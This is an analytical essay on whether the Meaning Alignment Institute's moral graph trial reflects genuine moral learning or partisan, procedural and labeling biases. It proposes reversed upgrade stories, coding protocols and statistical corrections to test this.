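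Rest and his colleagues also changed the theory in response to criticism. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) lists standard objections to Kohlberg's scheme, including that it is political ideology disguised as cognitive development. The revised theory keeps the idea that some moral thinking is more advanced but drops the image of development as a fixed staircase. Narvaez and colleagues explain that its definition of postconventional thinking covers any ideals for organizing society that people can share and openly debate. They think this includes the ideas of right-wing communitarian philosophers, who give the community more weight than Kohlberg did.

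### Measuring understanding separately

Marx's (2005) doctoral thesis, *Understanding The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning And Liberalism-Conservatism*, went further than most of this literature by measuring how well people understood moral arguments separately from how much they liked them. Understanding was weakly related to liberalism, and each independently predicted a preference for postconventional reasoning. Marx concluded that liberals seem somewhat more advanced than conservatives, but also start to prefer advanced-sounding arguments earlier in their development. The second effect appeared to be stronger, so the test overestimates how far ahead liberals are.

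If the same is true of upgrade stories, a drift could be partly learning and partly politics. To separate the two, researchers could ask raters, before they vote, to explain what the narrator thinks was wrong with the old value. If conservatives who reject a move from loyalty to care can explain the narrator's reasons as well as liberals can, it becomes harder to argue that they have failed to see something. Researchers could also ask Republicans to vote as they think Democrats would, and Democrats to vote as they think Republicans would. This would show whether the stories have a recognizable political slant, though Thoma and colleagues' objection would still apply, since raters can know which answer is liberal without their own answer depending on it.

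The comparison with Kohlberg is limited because Rest and his colleagues decided beforehand which considerations counted as advanced, and conservatives who disagreed got a lower score. Raters of a moral graph can reject an arrow, so conservatives have some power over the ranking. That answers part of the complaint against Kohlberg, but it also makes the result depend more on who takes part.

### Whether ideology comes first

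The argument so far has assumed that people's moral priorities lead them to their politics. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues summarize 2019 research by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith that suggests the reverse. People's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were less stable over time than their political ideology, and their ideology predicted their later answers much better than their answers predicted their later ideology. These findings don't prove that ideology causes moral priorities, because the less stable of two measures contains more random variation and so will usually look like the weaker predictor. But they make it hard to regard the moral foundations as fixed causes of political views.

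Events can also change people's priorities. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues describe two nationally representative surveys in which people expressed more enthusiasm for loyalty and less for fairness shortly after the London bombings of July 2005 than shortly before.

If ideology does shape moral priorities, the edges could still record a liberal direction, but for a different reason. Liberal raters might approve of a move toward care because they recognize it as something their side approves of. Their votes would look the same, but the edges would be less durable, since they could change after an attack or when the parties changed their message. A model trained on the graph would keep the political attitudes people held the week they voted, even if those attitudes later changed.

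Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues question whether the binding foundations are moral in the same sense as care and fairness. In their two studies, people who endorsed the binding foundations tended to have stronger needs to reduce uncertainty and threat, while endorsement of care and fairness correlated with empathy. Haidt and Graham reject this kind of argument as contempt for principles that liberals don't recognize as moral. A psychological need can draw someone to a principle without making the principle wrong, and empathy can mislead people too, so these correlations can't show whether a drift toward care would be progress.

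### What the votes should look like

On this view, the drift should be strong among liberals and weak or absent among conservatives. Testing this would require showing raters stories that run in both directions. In an invented example, liberals say the person became wiser in 75% of stories that move from a binding value to an individualizing one, but in only 45% of those that move the other way. Conservatives say so in 60% of both. Only the liberals favor one direction, but a majority vote of the combined group could make the resulting arrows look like agreement between the two groups.

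The prediction that liberals and conservatives will differ is firmer than the one that conservatives will show no drift. If conservatives rank authority and loyalty first, as Dolan's account of the Portuguese study suggests, their arrows should run toward the binding values. If they resemble the New York students, their arrows should lean slightly toward care and fairness. A small drift toward care and fairness among conservatives would therefore be compatible with this view, but a drift as strong as the liberals' would count heavily against it.

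## The case that the procedure produces the direction

An equal drift toward care and fairness in both parties would count against a partisan explanation, but it wouldn't show that the raters had learned anything, because the procedure could produce the same pattern. Before anyone votes, a chatbot turns each participant's opinion into a card. A language model then chooses two cards to compare, decides which comes second and writes a story in favor of moving from the first to the second. If any of these steps favors care and fairness, Republicans and Democrats will both be voting on material that already leans that way.

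### What the interview does to a rule

Klingefjord and colleagues give an example from each side of the abortion question. On the left, the slogan "Pro-choice" led in the interview to a criterion about encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. On the right, the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" led to a criterion about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience who could give her perspective. Both criteria came from real participants.

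The liberal slogan keeps most of its meaning because the woman still decides for herself. The religious rule loses its central feature because she no longer has to obey a leader and may instead consult a mentor. A reader would probably label the original rule as authority, but might label the new criterion as care or leave it unlabeled.

The change comes from the chatbot asking what good a rule protects. That question makes sense to someone who thinks rules serve a purpose, but someone who obeys a command because God gave it may have no deeper reason to offer. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote to its trial report that a rule doesn't always have an underlying value, and says the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person.

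The interview does not necessarily weaken binding values. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post, an interview that starts from "white supremacy" might arrive at "protecting my community", which is a loyalty value. According to the same post, the model words the cards so that people with different ideologies can embrace them, and the chatbot could "lead the witness" toward a card that doesn't represent the person's position.

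### From one message to a winning value

The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card began with three concerns: that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that the baby feels pain. These correspond roughly to the moral foundations of authority, purity and care. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare in college. They said they would have had an abortion then, because they were more concerned about themselves, but had since matured in their faith and stopped being pro-choice.

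Under the resulting card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card doesn't mention the baby's pain, the sacredness of life or the commandment against killing. It also leaves out the participant's conviction that only one religion is true, which made them hesitate to approve the card.

The subject changes from what God requires, in the first message, to what the user believes, and then to how the user grows, in the winning value, "Faith-anchored Personal Growth". The larger change happened in the interview. Before anyone voted, both cards were about the user, and neither mentioned the fetus or the commandment. Klingefjord and colleagues also describe the first card as much less ideological than the message, and the winner as less ideological still.

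This is a single, unusual case. The designers chose it because a language model had rated the message the most ideological response to the abortion question, so almost anything that followed would have looked milder.

In a fair test, researchers would code all three stages for every participant: the first message, the card they approved, and the winning card in that part of the graph. In an invented example with 200 participants, 80 first messages rest mainly on binding values, compared with 44 of the approved cards and 32 of the winning cards. The total falls by 48, and 36 of that fall happens during the interview, before the vote. Someone who compared only the first and last stages would miss this and might credit the whole fall to the raters' wisdom.

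Coding alone can't show whether the chatbot changed people's positions or helped them explain themselves. The Institute favors the second explanation and reports that people felt the cards represented what they cared about even better than their earlier answers did. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to write their own cards on a plain form. If those participants produced many more binding cards than interviewed participants did, the interview would be responsible for the difference.

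### Which value comes second

The published accounts don't explain how the language model selects which of two cards should be the wiser one, or report how often it wrote stories in both directions for the same pair. The Institute calls the two edges it dropped "bidirectional", which could mean that some pairs had a story in each direction, or only that many raters thought the person had become less wise.

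Any political leanings a model has could easily influence this choice. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, reports that language models from several companies generally give left-libertarian answers to political quizzes. Stray also describes a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which talking about politics with a model made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden, even though nobody had instructed the models to persuade them.

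Quiz answers are only indirect evidence of how a model would order two values cards. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* comes closer by presenting models with moral vignettes and comparing their judgments across the foundations. Researchers could test the choice directly by giving the model each pair many times, with the two cards in random order, and recording which one it picks as the wiser value. They would need the version of GPT-4 that the trial used, since a newer model may choose differently.

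### Why it is easy to get a yes

The steps that produce an upgrade story also favor the new value, because none of them involves checking whether the old value might have been wiser.

The trial's story about moving from discipline to curiosity, for example, is easy to reverse. In the reversed story, someone drops one hobby after another as soon as it gets difficult. A friend who practices the piano every morning persuades them to study astronomy on a fixed schedule, and the routine gets them through the dull parts until they love the subject more than before. Many raters would agree that this person became wiser too.

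Raters could sincerely agree with both stories, because a rigid person may need more curiosity and a scattered person more discipline. Neither answer would show that one value is wiser than the other. Taylor's test also requires that no account of the move back be equally convincing, which raters can't judge if they see only one direction.

Some people will also say yes without thinking much about the story, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may be hurrying or trying to be agreeable, and it's easy to agree with a story about someone who used to believe one thing and now knows better. Opposing votes don't cancel this tendency out, because a "no" isn't a vote for the reverse move.

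Even a mild tendency to say yes could fill a graph with edges. Suppose 15 raters judge each story, and each has a 65% chance of saying yes regardless of its content. About 89% of stories would then win a majority, so nearly every order the model chose would become an edge. Few raters would object to the direction, either. We would therefore expect the Institute's low count of disputed edges whether raters tended to say yes or the parties really agreed.

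### Writing the stories in both orders

The remedy is to write two matched stories for each pair of values, one in each direction. The stories should have the same length, similar settings and narrators who suffer comparable setbacks. Each rater should see only one of the two, chosen at random, because people who saw both might notice the reversal and try to make their answers consistent.

Let *a* be the raters' general readiness to say yes, and *d* the direction, meaning how much they favor a move toward the individualizing value. Then

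yes rate for binding → individualizing = a + d

yes rate for individualizing → binding = a − d

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *a* and leaves 2d, so the direction is half the difference between the two yes rates.

Suppose 75% say yes when the story moves from a loyalty value to a care value, and 55% say yes when it moves the other way. The direction is (75 − 55)/2, or 10 percentage points toward care. A team that wrote only the first story would see a result 25 points above an even split, but 15 of those points come from a general readiness to say yes. Each story gets a majority of yes answers, so a majority rule would draw arrows in both directions between the two values. If the model had written only one story, the graph would show only that story's arrow.

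Using both orders also solves the problem of the baseline *b* by setting it to one half. If every cross-group pair has a story in each direction, and the arrow goes to the value with the higher yes rate, raters with no preference would send about half the arrows each way.

Half the difference between the two rates can understate the direction among attentive raters. If 30% of raters say yes to everything, and the others say yes to 64% of stories in one direction and 36% in the other, the overall rates are again about 75% and 55%. Half the difference is then about 10 points overall, but 14 points among the attentive raters. The measure also works poorly when both rates are close to 100%, because they can then differ only slightly. Researchers should therefore publish both rates as well as the result.

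If yes-saying and the model's choice of order produced the drift, *d* should fall to around zero in both parties. A clearly positive *d* in both would mean the drift has some other source, possibly shared learning.

### How far model-written arguments move people

Reversing the stories cancels their persuasive effect only if both versions are equally persuasive. A model whose stories about compassion are more moving than its stories about loyalty would still bias the result toward compassion. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how large this bias could be.

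*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to a model. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, further than its written message did. This implies that the message alone moved them by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The upgrade story published from the moral graph trial is roughly 110 words long and contains no facts or evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they supplied plenty of information, and that storytelling was among the less effective strategies.

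PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes other experiments in which opposing arguments shifted political attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and interactive chats did no better than a single generic message. The two sets of results conflict on whether conversation helps, but both suggest that a short text can move opinions by a few points.

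Moral judgments can change too. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, then showed them ChatGPT's argument for the opposite answer. About 32% reversed their judgment when the sacrifice meant pulling a switch, and 37% when it meant pushing a man off a bridge. Some would probably have reversed anyway, and the study had no comparison group that judged twice without seeing a counterargument. People who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it. Raters of upgrade stories may be similarly easy to sway, since they often judge comparisons they have never considered before.

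Stories may persuade people better than other arguments do. *ARGUS* (2026) analyzed more than 960,000 online comments and found that those containing a story had about 86% higher odds of changing someone's mind, after adjusting for length and differences between authors. But commenters chose when to tell a story, so the story may not have caused the whole difference. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that emotional, model-written letters about climate change increased parents' empathy without consistently changing their behavior. Increased empathy could still affect a moral graph, because a rater only has to click "yes".

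None of these experiments measured votes on wisdom, so their figures can't be used to correct *d*, but they show that a difference in writing quality could matter. In the invented example above, if better writing had added 8 points to the yes rate for stories that move toward care, it would account for 4 of the 10 points of direction.

Using several writers for each pair would help. Researchers could also adapt Stray's test of political neutrality, which looks for the answer that the largest equal share of each side considers fair to its view. A single upgrade story can't be fair to both values, because it always favors one over the other, so people who hold each value could read both stories and say whether the pair treats their value fairly. Researchers would then keep the pairs that both groups approve at similarly high rates. These readers should not also be raters.

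The interview raises a separate problem, because participants vote after talking to the chatbot. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with either a chatbot that argued from moral rules or one that argued from consequences. Afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward rules and by 0.98 in their inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the shift toward rules also reduced support for policies that the chatbot had never discussed, including one on abortion freedom.

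The trial's chatbot asked questions and did not argue for a theory, so its effect was probably smaller. But if it did make people more sympathetic to personal reflection, that sympathy would affect their votes on stories in both orders, so reversing the stories would not remove it. The group that writes its own cards on a plain form would also help here, because its votes would show what raters think without the interview.

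### What people want from a chatbot

The cards describe what "ChatGPT should" do, and this framing may favor autonomy whatever a rater's politics. A conservative Christian may believe that a pastor has authority over a girl in his church but that a company's software has none. That person could reasonably want ChatGPT to respect the girl's conscience and the pastor to tell her what scripture requires. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person in the same situation, such as a therapist.

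Writing the stories in both orders doesn't remove this effect either, because raters who want a chatbot to defer to its users will favor autonomy in both. Their preference is sincere, but it is about the proper role of a chatbot. Two raters may also be answering different questions, because the narrators of the upgrade stories talk about their own lives while the cards beside the stories give instructions for ChatGPT.

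Researchers could show half the raters cards that begin "ChatGPT should" and the other half cards that begin "A trusted adult should". If raters favored care and fairness by 10 points for ChatGPT and 3 for the adult, most of the 10-point preference would come from people's views about chatbots. A developer training a chatbot could still use the 10-point figure, but only the 3 points would support a broader claim that care is wiser than authority.

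### The designers' reply

Klingefjord and colleagues list model bias among the limitations of their method. They say more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway participants, and they suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' chats.

The Institute also has a reason for wanting the stories to influence people. As in a deliberative assembly, raters learn the reasons for a change before they vote on it, and 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. Stray similarly argues that a political chatbot built never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments. The stories' influence is acceptable if they persuade by making a good point, but not if stories for the opposite change would have worked equally well. Similarly, the Institute would let a superintelligent AI extend the graph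 only if the AI were unable to make arbitrary transitions sound good. Testing stories in both directions would show whether GPT-4 already fails that condition.

Real stories would include changes that a model might not generate. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" had described going from being willing to have an abortion in college to following the Bible. This change, from personal choice toward religious authority, runs against the suspected drift, and the chatbot described it as a process of maturation. The change appears on neither the participant's card nor the winning card.

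But real stories would also be imbalanced, because the mix would depend on which changes people happen to have gone through. If three times as many participants had left a strict church as had joined one, most of the stories would describe a move away from authority, even if both groups were equally sure they had grown wiser. Researchers would still need to show raters equal numbers of stories in each direction.

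## Deciding which foundation a value belongs to

Counting cross-group edges requires first labeling each value with a foundation. Researchers usually label texts with moral foundations by counting words, training a classifier, prompting a language model or asking people. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from tweets, news stories and online comments, which often condemn somebody. A values card is a short text that describes something good and advises a chatbot. "Religious Adherence", for example, has 46 words including its title and describes no wrongdoing.

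### Counting words

Graham and Haidt's Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words that signal each foundation, and a program counts how many of them appear in a text. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues produced a second version in 2019, and in 2021 Frederic Hopp and colleagues published an extended dictionary based on crowd workers' judgments. Skórski notes that such lists capture context and nuance poorly.

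A single word can decide how a word list scores a card. "Religious Adherence" mentions "feelings of loyalty and blessing", so a list would score it for loyalty, although the card is mainly about religious observance. "Inspiring Discipline" uses "discipline" or "disciplined" six times. The card will look like an extreme case of authority if a list counts that word under authority, and may score zero if the list omits it.

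Word lists also miss values that people express in ordinary language. One criterion that Klingefjord and colleagues collected was whether ChatGPT could help someone see their life through the eyes of an older person. Many readers would recognize respect for elders in that, but it contains no word like "obey" or "tradition". Word lists are useful for spotting odd results from another method because anyone can check why a text got its score. However, they are too crude to label cards on their own.

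### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. Researchers often start with BERT, a language model from 2018, and adjust it to match the human labels as closely as possible. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, did this with 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled. The annotators recorded whether each tweet expressed the positive side of a foundation, such as care, or the negative side, such as harm.

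Ren and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 100. For the positive side of each foundation, the side that matters for values cards, the standard classifier scored 59 on fairness, 56 on care, 53 on loyalty, 41 on authority and 34 on purity. On a moral graph, it would therefore make many more mistakes about authority and purity than about care.

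Much of the difficulty came from differences among the annotators. When Ren and colleagues added a layer that learned each annotator's labeling habits, the score for positive purity rose from 34 to 60. One annotator could label a tweet as purity when another did not, and the standard classifier had no information about which annotator's label it was predicting. Some of the improvement may come from subject matter, because different groups of annotators had labeled different collections of tweets.

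The subject of the training texts matters too. Skórski reports that, in the same body of tweets, at least one annotator saw purity in 53% of those about the MeToo movement, compared with 9% of those about the 2015 unrest in Baltimore. A classifier trained on these tweets may learn to associate purity with sexual misconduct, which would help little in classifying a card about faith.

### Prompting a language model

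A language model can label a card without any training examples. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *MoVa* that asking about all five foundations in one prompt works much better than asking about each one separately. On Reddit comments, the single prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for authority from 21 to 43 and its score for purity from 14 to 38. Seeing its answers on the other foundations seems to help the model judge each one, since it did about as well as with the single prompt when it judged one foundation with its answers on the other four in view. Adding definitions, examples or word lists did not significantly improve the results further.

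Chen and colleagues found that a prompted model did better than a trained classifier on new kinds of text, though the classifier did better on the kinds it had learned from. The new text included two collections of moral rules of thumb, averaging 7.6 words each. These rules are among the published texts most similar to values cards, so a prompted model is probably a better choice for the cards than a classifier trained on tweets.

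Published results disagree about how well prompted models identify moral values. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 on 3,000 tweets, about half of them hate speech, in four languages. F1 scores for moral categories were often below 35. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which draws on more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 texts, reports that leading models do about as well as the best human annotators. The models miss fewer moral values than people do but produce slightly more false positives.

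The measures differed as well as the texts. *Beyond Human Judgment* uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on texts that express a foundation and on texts that don't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts express purity, and that a model finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, but only 80 of the 215 texts it flagged express purity, so its F1 score is 51. The F1 score is more worrying for a moral graph, because most of the values the model labeled as purity would be something else.

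The two papers also treat disagreement differently. *Beyond Human Judgment* models the uncertainty in the human labels, while a study that treats one set of labels as correct will count some defensible answers as errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini labeled the statement "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" with liberty. Most readers would probably agree, but the human labels did not include it.

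In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o's labels for advice matched human labels 88% of the time. This is encouraging, but deciding which foundation a card expresses is harder. GPT-4o only had to judge how well a piece of advice fit a particular action, in dilemmas that the researchers had already assigned to a foundation.

Different models can also produce different graphs. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, had three models label the same 33,020 actions in moral dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini found authority in 2,523 of them and GLM-4-Plus in 1,693. They accepted any label that two of the three models agreed on and asked people to settle the rest. This removes a bias peculiar to one model but not one that the models share. All three models used care most and purity least, and these made up 38% and 3% of the final labels. That may describe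 the dilemmas accurately, but values cards could lead models to overuse the care label, since nearly every card describes a chatbot helping someone. The prompt should tell the model to ignore the helping itself and label the purpose of the help.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current ones are far more capable and may well score higher, but people will still disagree about the right answer.

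### How far people agree

Human coders are the usual standard for judging the other methods, but their agreement is often modest. Ren and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was low to moderate on every foundation, and noticeably lower on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the three binding foundations are more ambiguous. Knowing who had labeled a tweet improved their predictions by about 20 points each for authority and purity, 11 for loyalty, 10 for care and 7 for fairness. This suggests that loyalty labels depend on the labeler only slightly more than care labels do.

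Some of the gap in agreement may exist because annotators used purity less often than care. Purity made up 9% of their labels and care 20%, and agreement measures that correct for chance tend to be lower for rare categories even when coders are equally careful. Ren and colleagues also had no information about the annotators' politics, so they could not check whether liberals and conservatives read the tweets differently.

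Agreement on binding values isn't always low. Trager and colleagues had two people label each Portuguese tweet and then discuss their disagreements. Agreement afterward was substantial or better in every category, and among the highest for loyalty. But there were only two coders, and their labels were no longer independent after the discussion. For a moral graph, coders should practice on cards from outside the graph and discuss their disagreements, then label the graph's own cards independently.

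### Whether there are really two groups

Even if every card were labeled correctly, the foundations themselves could be divided differently. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality (people getting the same treatment or outcome) and proportionality (people getting what they have earned). A card about rewarding hard work and a card about sharing equally would both have counted as fairness under the older scheme, though many people who like one would dislike the other.

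Atari and colleagues also cast doubt on the division into individualizing and binding foundations. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), their analyses of questionnaire answers showed that the connections among the foundations vary considerably between societies. In many places the foundations form one connected network instead of two clusters. The division may partly reflect how researchers measured morality in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

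Language models don't reproduce the division either. Yu and colleagues measured the distances between the foundations in the internal representations of 14 open models, the patterns of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, as the theory predicts. But in 12 of the models fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in 12 purity was separate from the other four.

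Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, also found no sign of the two groups in three smaller models, with liberty added as a sixth foundation. That test could not settle much, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted grouping had fit best, the p-value would have been 0.10. Care and purity were the most consistent pair, which conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that purity is separate from the other foundations. How the foundations group evidently depends on which texts and methods researchers use.

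Yu and colleagues caution that their results describe language models and do not test human moral psychology. The results are still relevant if a model labels the values. Confusing loyalty with authority would not change the count, since both are binding values, but confusing fairness with authority would move cards from one group to the other, so researchers should check for that error in particular.

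People's priorities may not divide into two groups either. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people living in 22 countries to rank 140 short moral statements. The rankings fell into three outlooks, which the researchers called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. The sample is small, and the study grouped people rather than foundations. Still, the third outlook suggests that people who care about liberty may not all think like people who care mainly about compassion.

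The two groups are still worth using for a trial in the United States, because they roughly match how liberals and conservatives there differ. But researchers should also report the arrows for each pair of foundations. If all the drift came from arrows between authority and care, a single total for "binding" values would not show that loyalty and purity contributed nothing.

### A coding protocol

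A moral graph the size of the 2023 trial's has 85 cards, few enough for people to label all by hand. Six coders, three liberal and three conservative, would be a reasonable number. They should see the cards in random order, without the arrows, votes, upgrade stories or the original question, any of which could sway their scores.

Coders would first decide whether the card expresses any moral concern, as Trager and colleagues' annotators did. If it doesn't, they choose "none". Otherwise they score it from 0 to 1 on care, equality, proportionality, liberty, loyalty, authority and purity, where 0 means the concern is absent and 1 means the value rests entirely on it. A card can score high on several concerns, because they often occur together. Coders should also mark the words that justify each score, which makes it easier to find out later why they disagreed.

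Liberty needs its own code because it is common and hard to classify. Wu and colleagues' models labeled 20% of the actions as liberty, second only to care. A coder who counted autonomy as fairness, as *ValueGraph* does, would put a card like "Informed Autonomy" in the individualizing group. Under a separate liberty code, the card would probably belong to neither group. Since this choice could determine whether the graph shows a drift, researchers should publish the results under both codings.

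To turn scores into labels, researchers would average the scores within each political side, then average the two results. A card's binding score is its highest score among loyalty, authority and purity, and its individualizing score is its highest among care, equality and proportionality. The card joins a group if that group's score is at least 0.5 and at least 0.2 higher than the other group's. These thresholds are arbitrary, so researchers should choose them before looking at the arrows and show how the result changes under a few alternatives.

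The table below applies this to three real cards from the trial. The scores are invented, and "none" counts as zero on everything.

| Card | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Chose "none" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Adherence | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 of 6 | Binding |
| Inspiring Discipline | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 of 6 | Neither |
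| Igniting Curiosity | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 | Neither |

"Religious Adherence" counts partly as liberty because ChatGPT follows it by supporting the user's own beliefs, whatever they are. It remains a binding value even if researchers count liberty as individualizing, since its 0.7 for binding foundations is well above its 0.3 for liberty.

Half of the coders see authority in "Inspiring Discipline", and the other half see a practical skill. The choice would matter for any edge that joined this card to a care value, but the edge to "Igniting Curiosity" stays out of the count either way.

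Researchers should report alpha separately for each code, across all six coders and within each political side. A single overall alpha could be high because coders agree about care, even if they barely agree about purity. If conservatives agree with one another about purity, and liberals do too, but the two sides disagree, more training probably won't help because the sides mean different things by "purity".

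### What random mistakes do

Coding mistakes that are unrelated to the arrows make a drift look smaller. Suppose every card belongs to one of the two groups and coders put 15% of cards in the wrong one at random. An arrow that really runs forward, from a binding value to an individualizing one, counts as forward if both labels are right, which happens with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. It counts as backward if both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. If only one is wrong, the two cards appear to belong to the same group and the arrow counts in neither direction. On average, each forward arrow therefore adds 0.7225 − 0.0225 = 0.7 to the difference between forward and backward arrows, instead of 1.

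Edges within a group add nothing to this difference on average, because a mistake that turns one into a cross-group edge is equally likely to do so in either direction.

Take an invented graph with 24 cross-group edges, 18 of them running forward, and 16 edges within a group. After the mistakes, the expected counts are

forward: 18 × 0.7225 + 6 × 0.0225 + 16 × 0.1275 ≈ 15.2

backward: 6 × 0.7225 + 18 × 0.0225 + 16 × 0.1275 ≈ 6.8

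where 0.1275 is 0.15 × 0.85, the chance that a particular card on an edge is mislabeled and the other is not. The result is about 15 forward arrows out of 22. The difference has shrunk from 12 to 8.4, a factor of 0.7, and the drift against a baseline of one half has fallen from 25 percentage points to 19. These are averages. One card can sit on several edges, so a single mistake may change several arrows at once.

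Coders probably make more mistakes about binding values, but this alone doesn't create a drift. If they mislabel 25% of binding cards and 5% of individualizing ones, the difference is multiplied by 1 − 0.25 − 0.05, again 0.7.

Cards that belong to neither group cause more trouble. Suppose a graph has 20 arrows from binding values to values like curiosity, and only 4 in the opposite direction. If coders mistake 15% of those unaffiliated values for care or fairness, they add three forward arrows and fewer than one backward arrow. The graph will seem to favor care and fairness when it actually favors values like curiosity. The main protection is a clear "none" option and coders who are willing to use it.

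### Mistakes that create a drift

The most dangerous coding mistakes are those that depend on which end of the arrow a card is at. Cards that win votes may tend to sound thoughtful and gentle, and coders may mistake a gentle tone for care. "Faith-anchored Personal Growth" is a good candidate for this mistake because its title sounds like self-help. Hiding the arrows from the coders won't prevent this, because the wording hints at which cards won.

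In another invented graph, 12 cross-group arrows run forward and 12 run backward, so there is no drift. Another 8 arrows join two binding values, and 8 join two individualizing ones. For simplicity, each card is either always at the head of its arrows or always at the tail. Coders mislabel a quarter of the binding cards at the heads of arrows as care and label every other card correctly.

Three of the 12 backward arrows now seem to join two individualizing values, which leaves 9. Two of the arrows between binding values now seem to run from binding to individualizing, which raises the forward total to 14 out of 23, or 61%. A graph with no drift therefore appears to have a drift of 11 percentage points. Adding more coders wouldn't correct this if they all respond to the same tone.

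Researchers could test for this by preparing a plain version of every card, with no title or summary, just a neutrally worded list of what to pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues already use only the cards' lists when they search for duplicates. Half the coders would label the original cards and half the plain ones. If the drift is much smaller with the plain cards, tone probably caused part of it. Researchers could also ask a separate group to rate how wise each card sounds, then check whether coders gave higher care scores to the wiser-sounding originals than to their plain versions.

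### Correcting machine labels with a hand-coded sample

A moral graph with thousands of cards would be too large to label by hand. Researchers would want a language model to do most of the work, but its mistakes could follow the arrows in the same way. Naoki Egami and colleagues developed a remedy called design-based supervised learning. A model labels everything, people label a random sample, and researchers use the differences in the sample to correct the total:

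corrected count = machine count + (hand count in sample − machine count in sample) / π

Here π is the probability that an edge enters the sample. Because the researchers chose the sample at random and know π, this gives the correct count on average if the hand labels are right. That holds however many mistakes the model makes and whatever pattern they follow.

Suppose a model finds 650 forward and 350 backward arrows in an invented graph of 2,000 edges. Coders label the cards on a random 200 edges, so π is 0.1. In that sample the model counts 68 forward arrows and 33 backward ones, while the coders count 60 and 37. The corrected totals are

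forward: 650 + (60 − 68)/0.1 = 570

backward: 350 + (37 − 33)/0.1 = 390

The forward share falls from 65% to 59%. Multiplying the coders' counts by ten would have given 600 and 370. The model's labels improve on that estimate because they show that the sample happened to include slightly too many forward arrows.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the coders and the model disagree on 40 of the 200 edges, and each disagreement changes the difference between forward and backward arrows by one, the corrected difference of 180 has a standard error of about 60. A more accurate model or a larger sample would reduce the standard error. Coders should see the sampled cards one at a time, in random order, so that they can't tell which ones share an edge.

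The method assumes the hand labels are correct, so if the coders mistake a gentle tone for care, the corrected count will contain the same mistake. Researchers should therefore calculate the drift twice, once with the liberal coders' labels and once with the conservative coders'. If the drift appears under only one set of labels, the two groups of coders disagree about what the cards mean, and analyzing the votes can't resolve that disagreement.

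## Testing whether the imbalance exceeds chance

Suppose the coders have finished, and their labels give the invented graph of 24 cross-group edges, 18 of which run forward, from a binding value to an individualizing one. Twenty-four tosses of a fair coin will sometimes produce 18 heads, so the imbalance may be luck. The simplest check is the sign test, which treats every edge as a toss. If both directions are equally likely, the probability of 18 or more forward edges is

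P(k ≥ 18) = [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.011

where C(24,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 edges out of 24. Eighteen backward edges would have been just as notable, so researchers double the figure, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.023. Raters with no tendency in either direction would produce an imbalance this large in about one graph out of 44. With 17 forward edges, p would be 0.064, on the other side of the usual threshold of 0.05.

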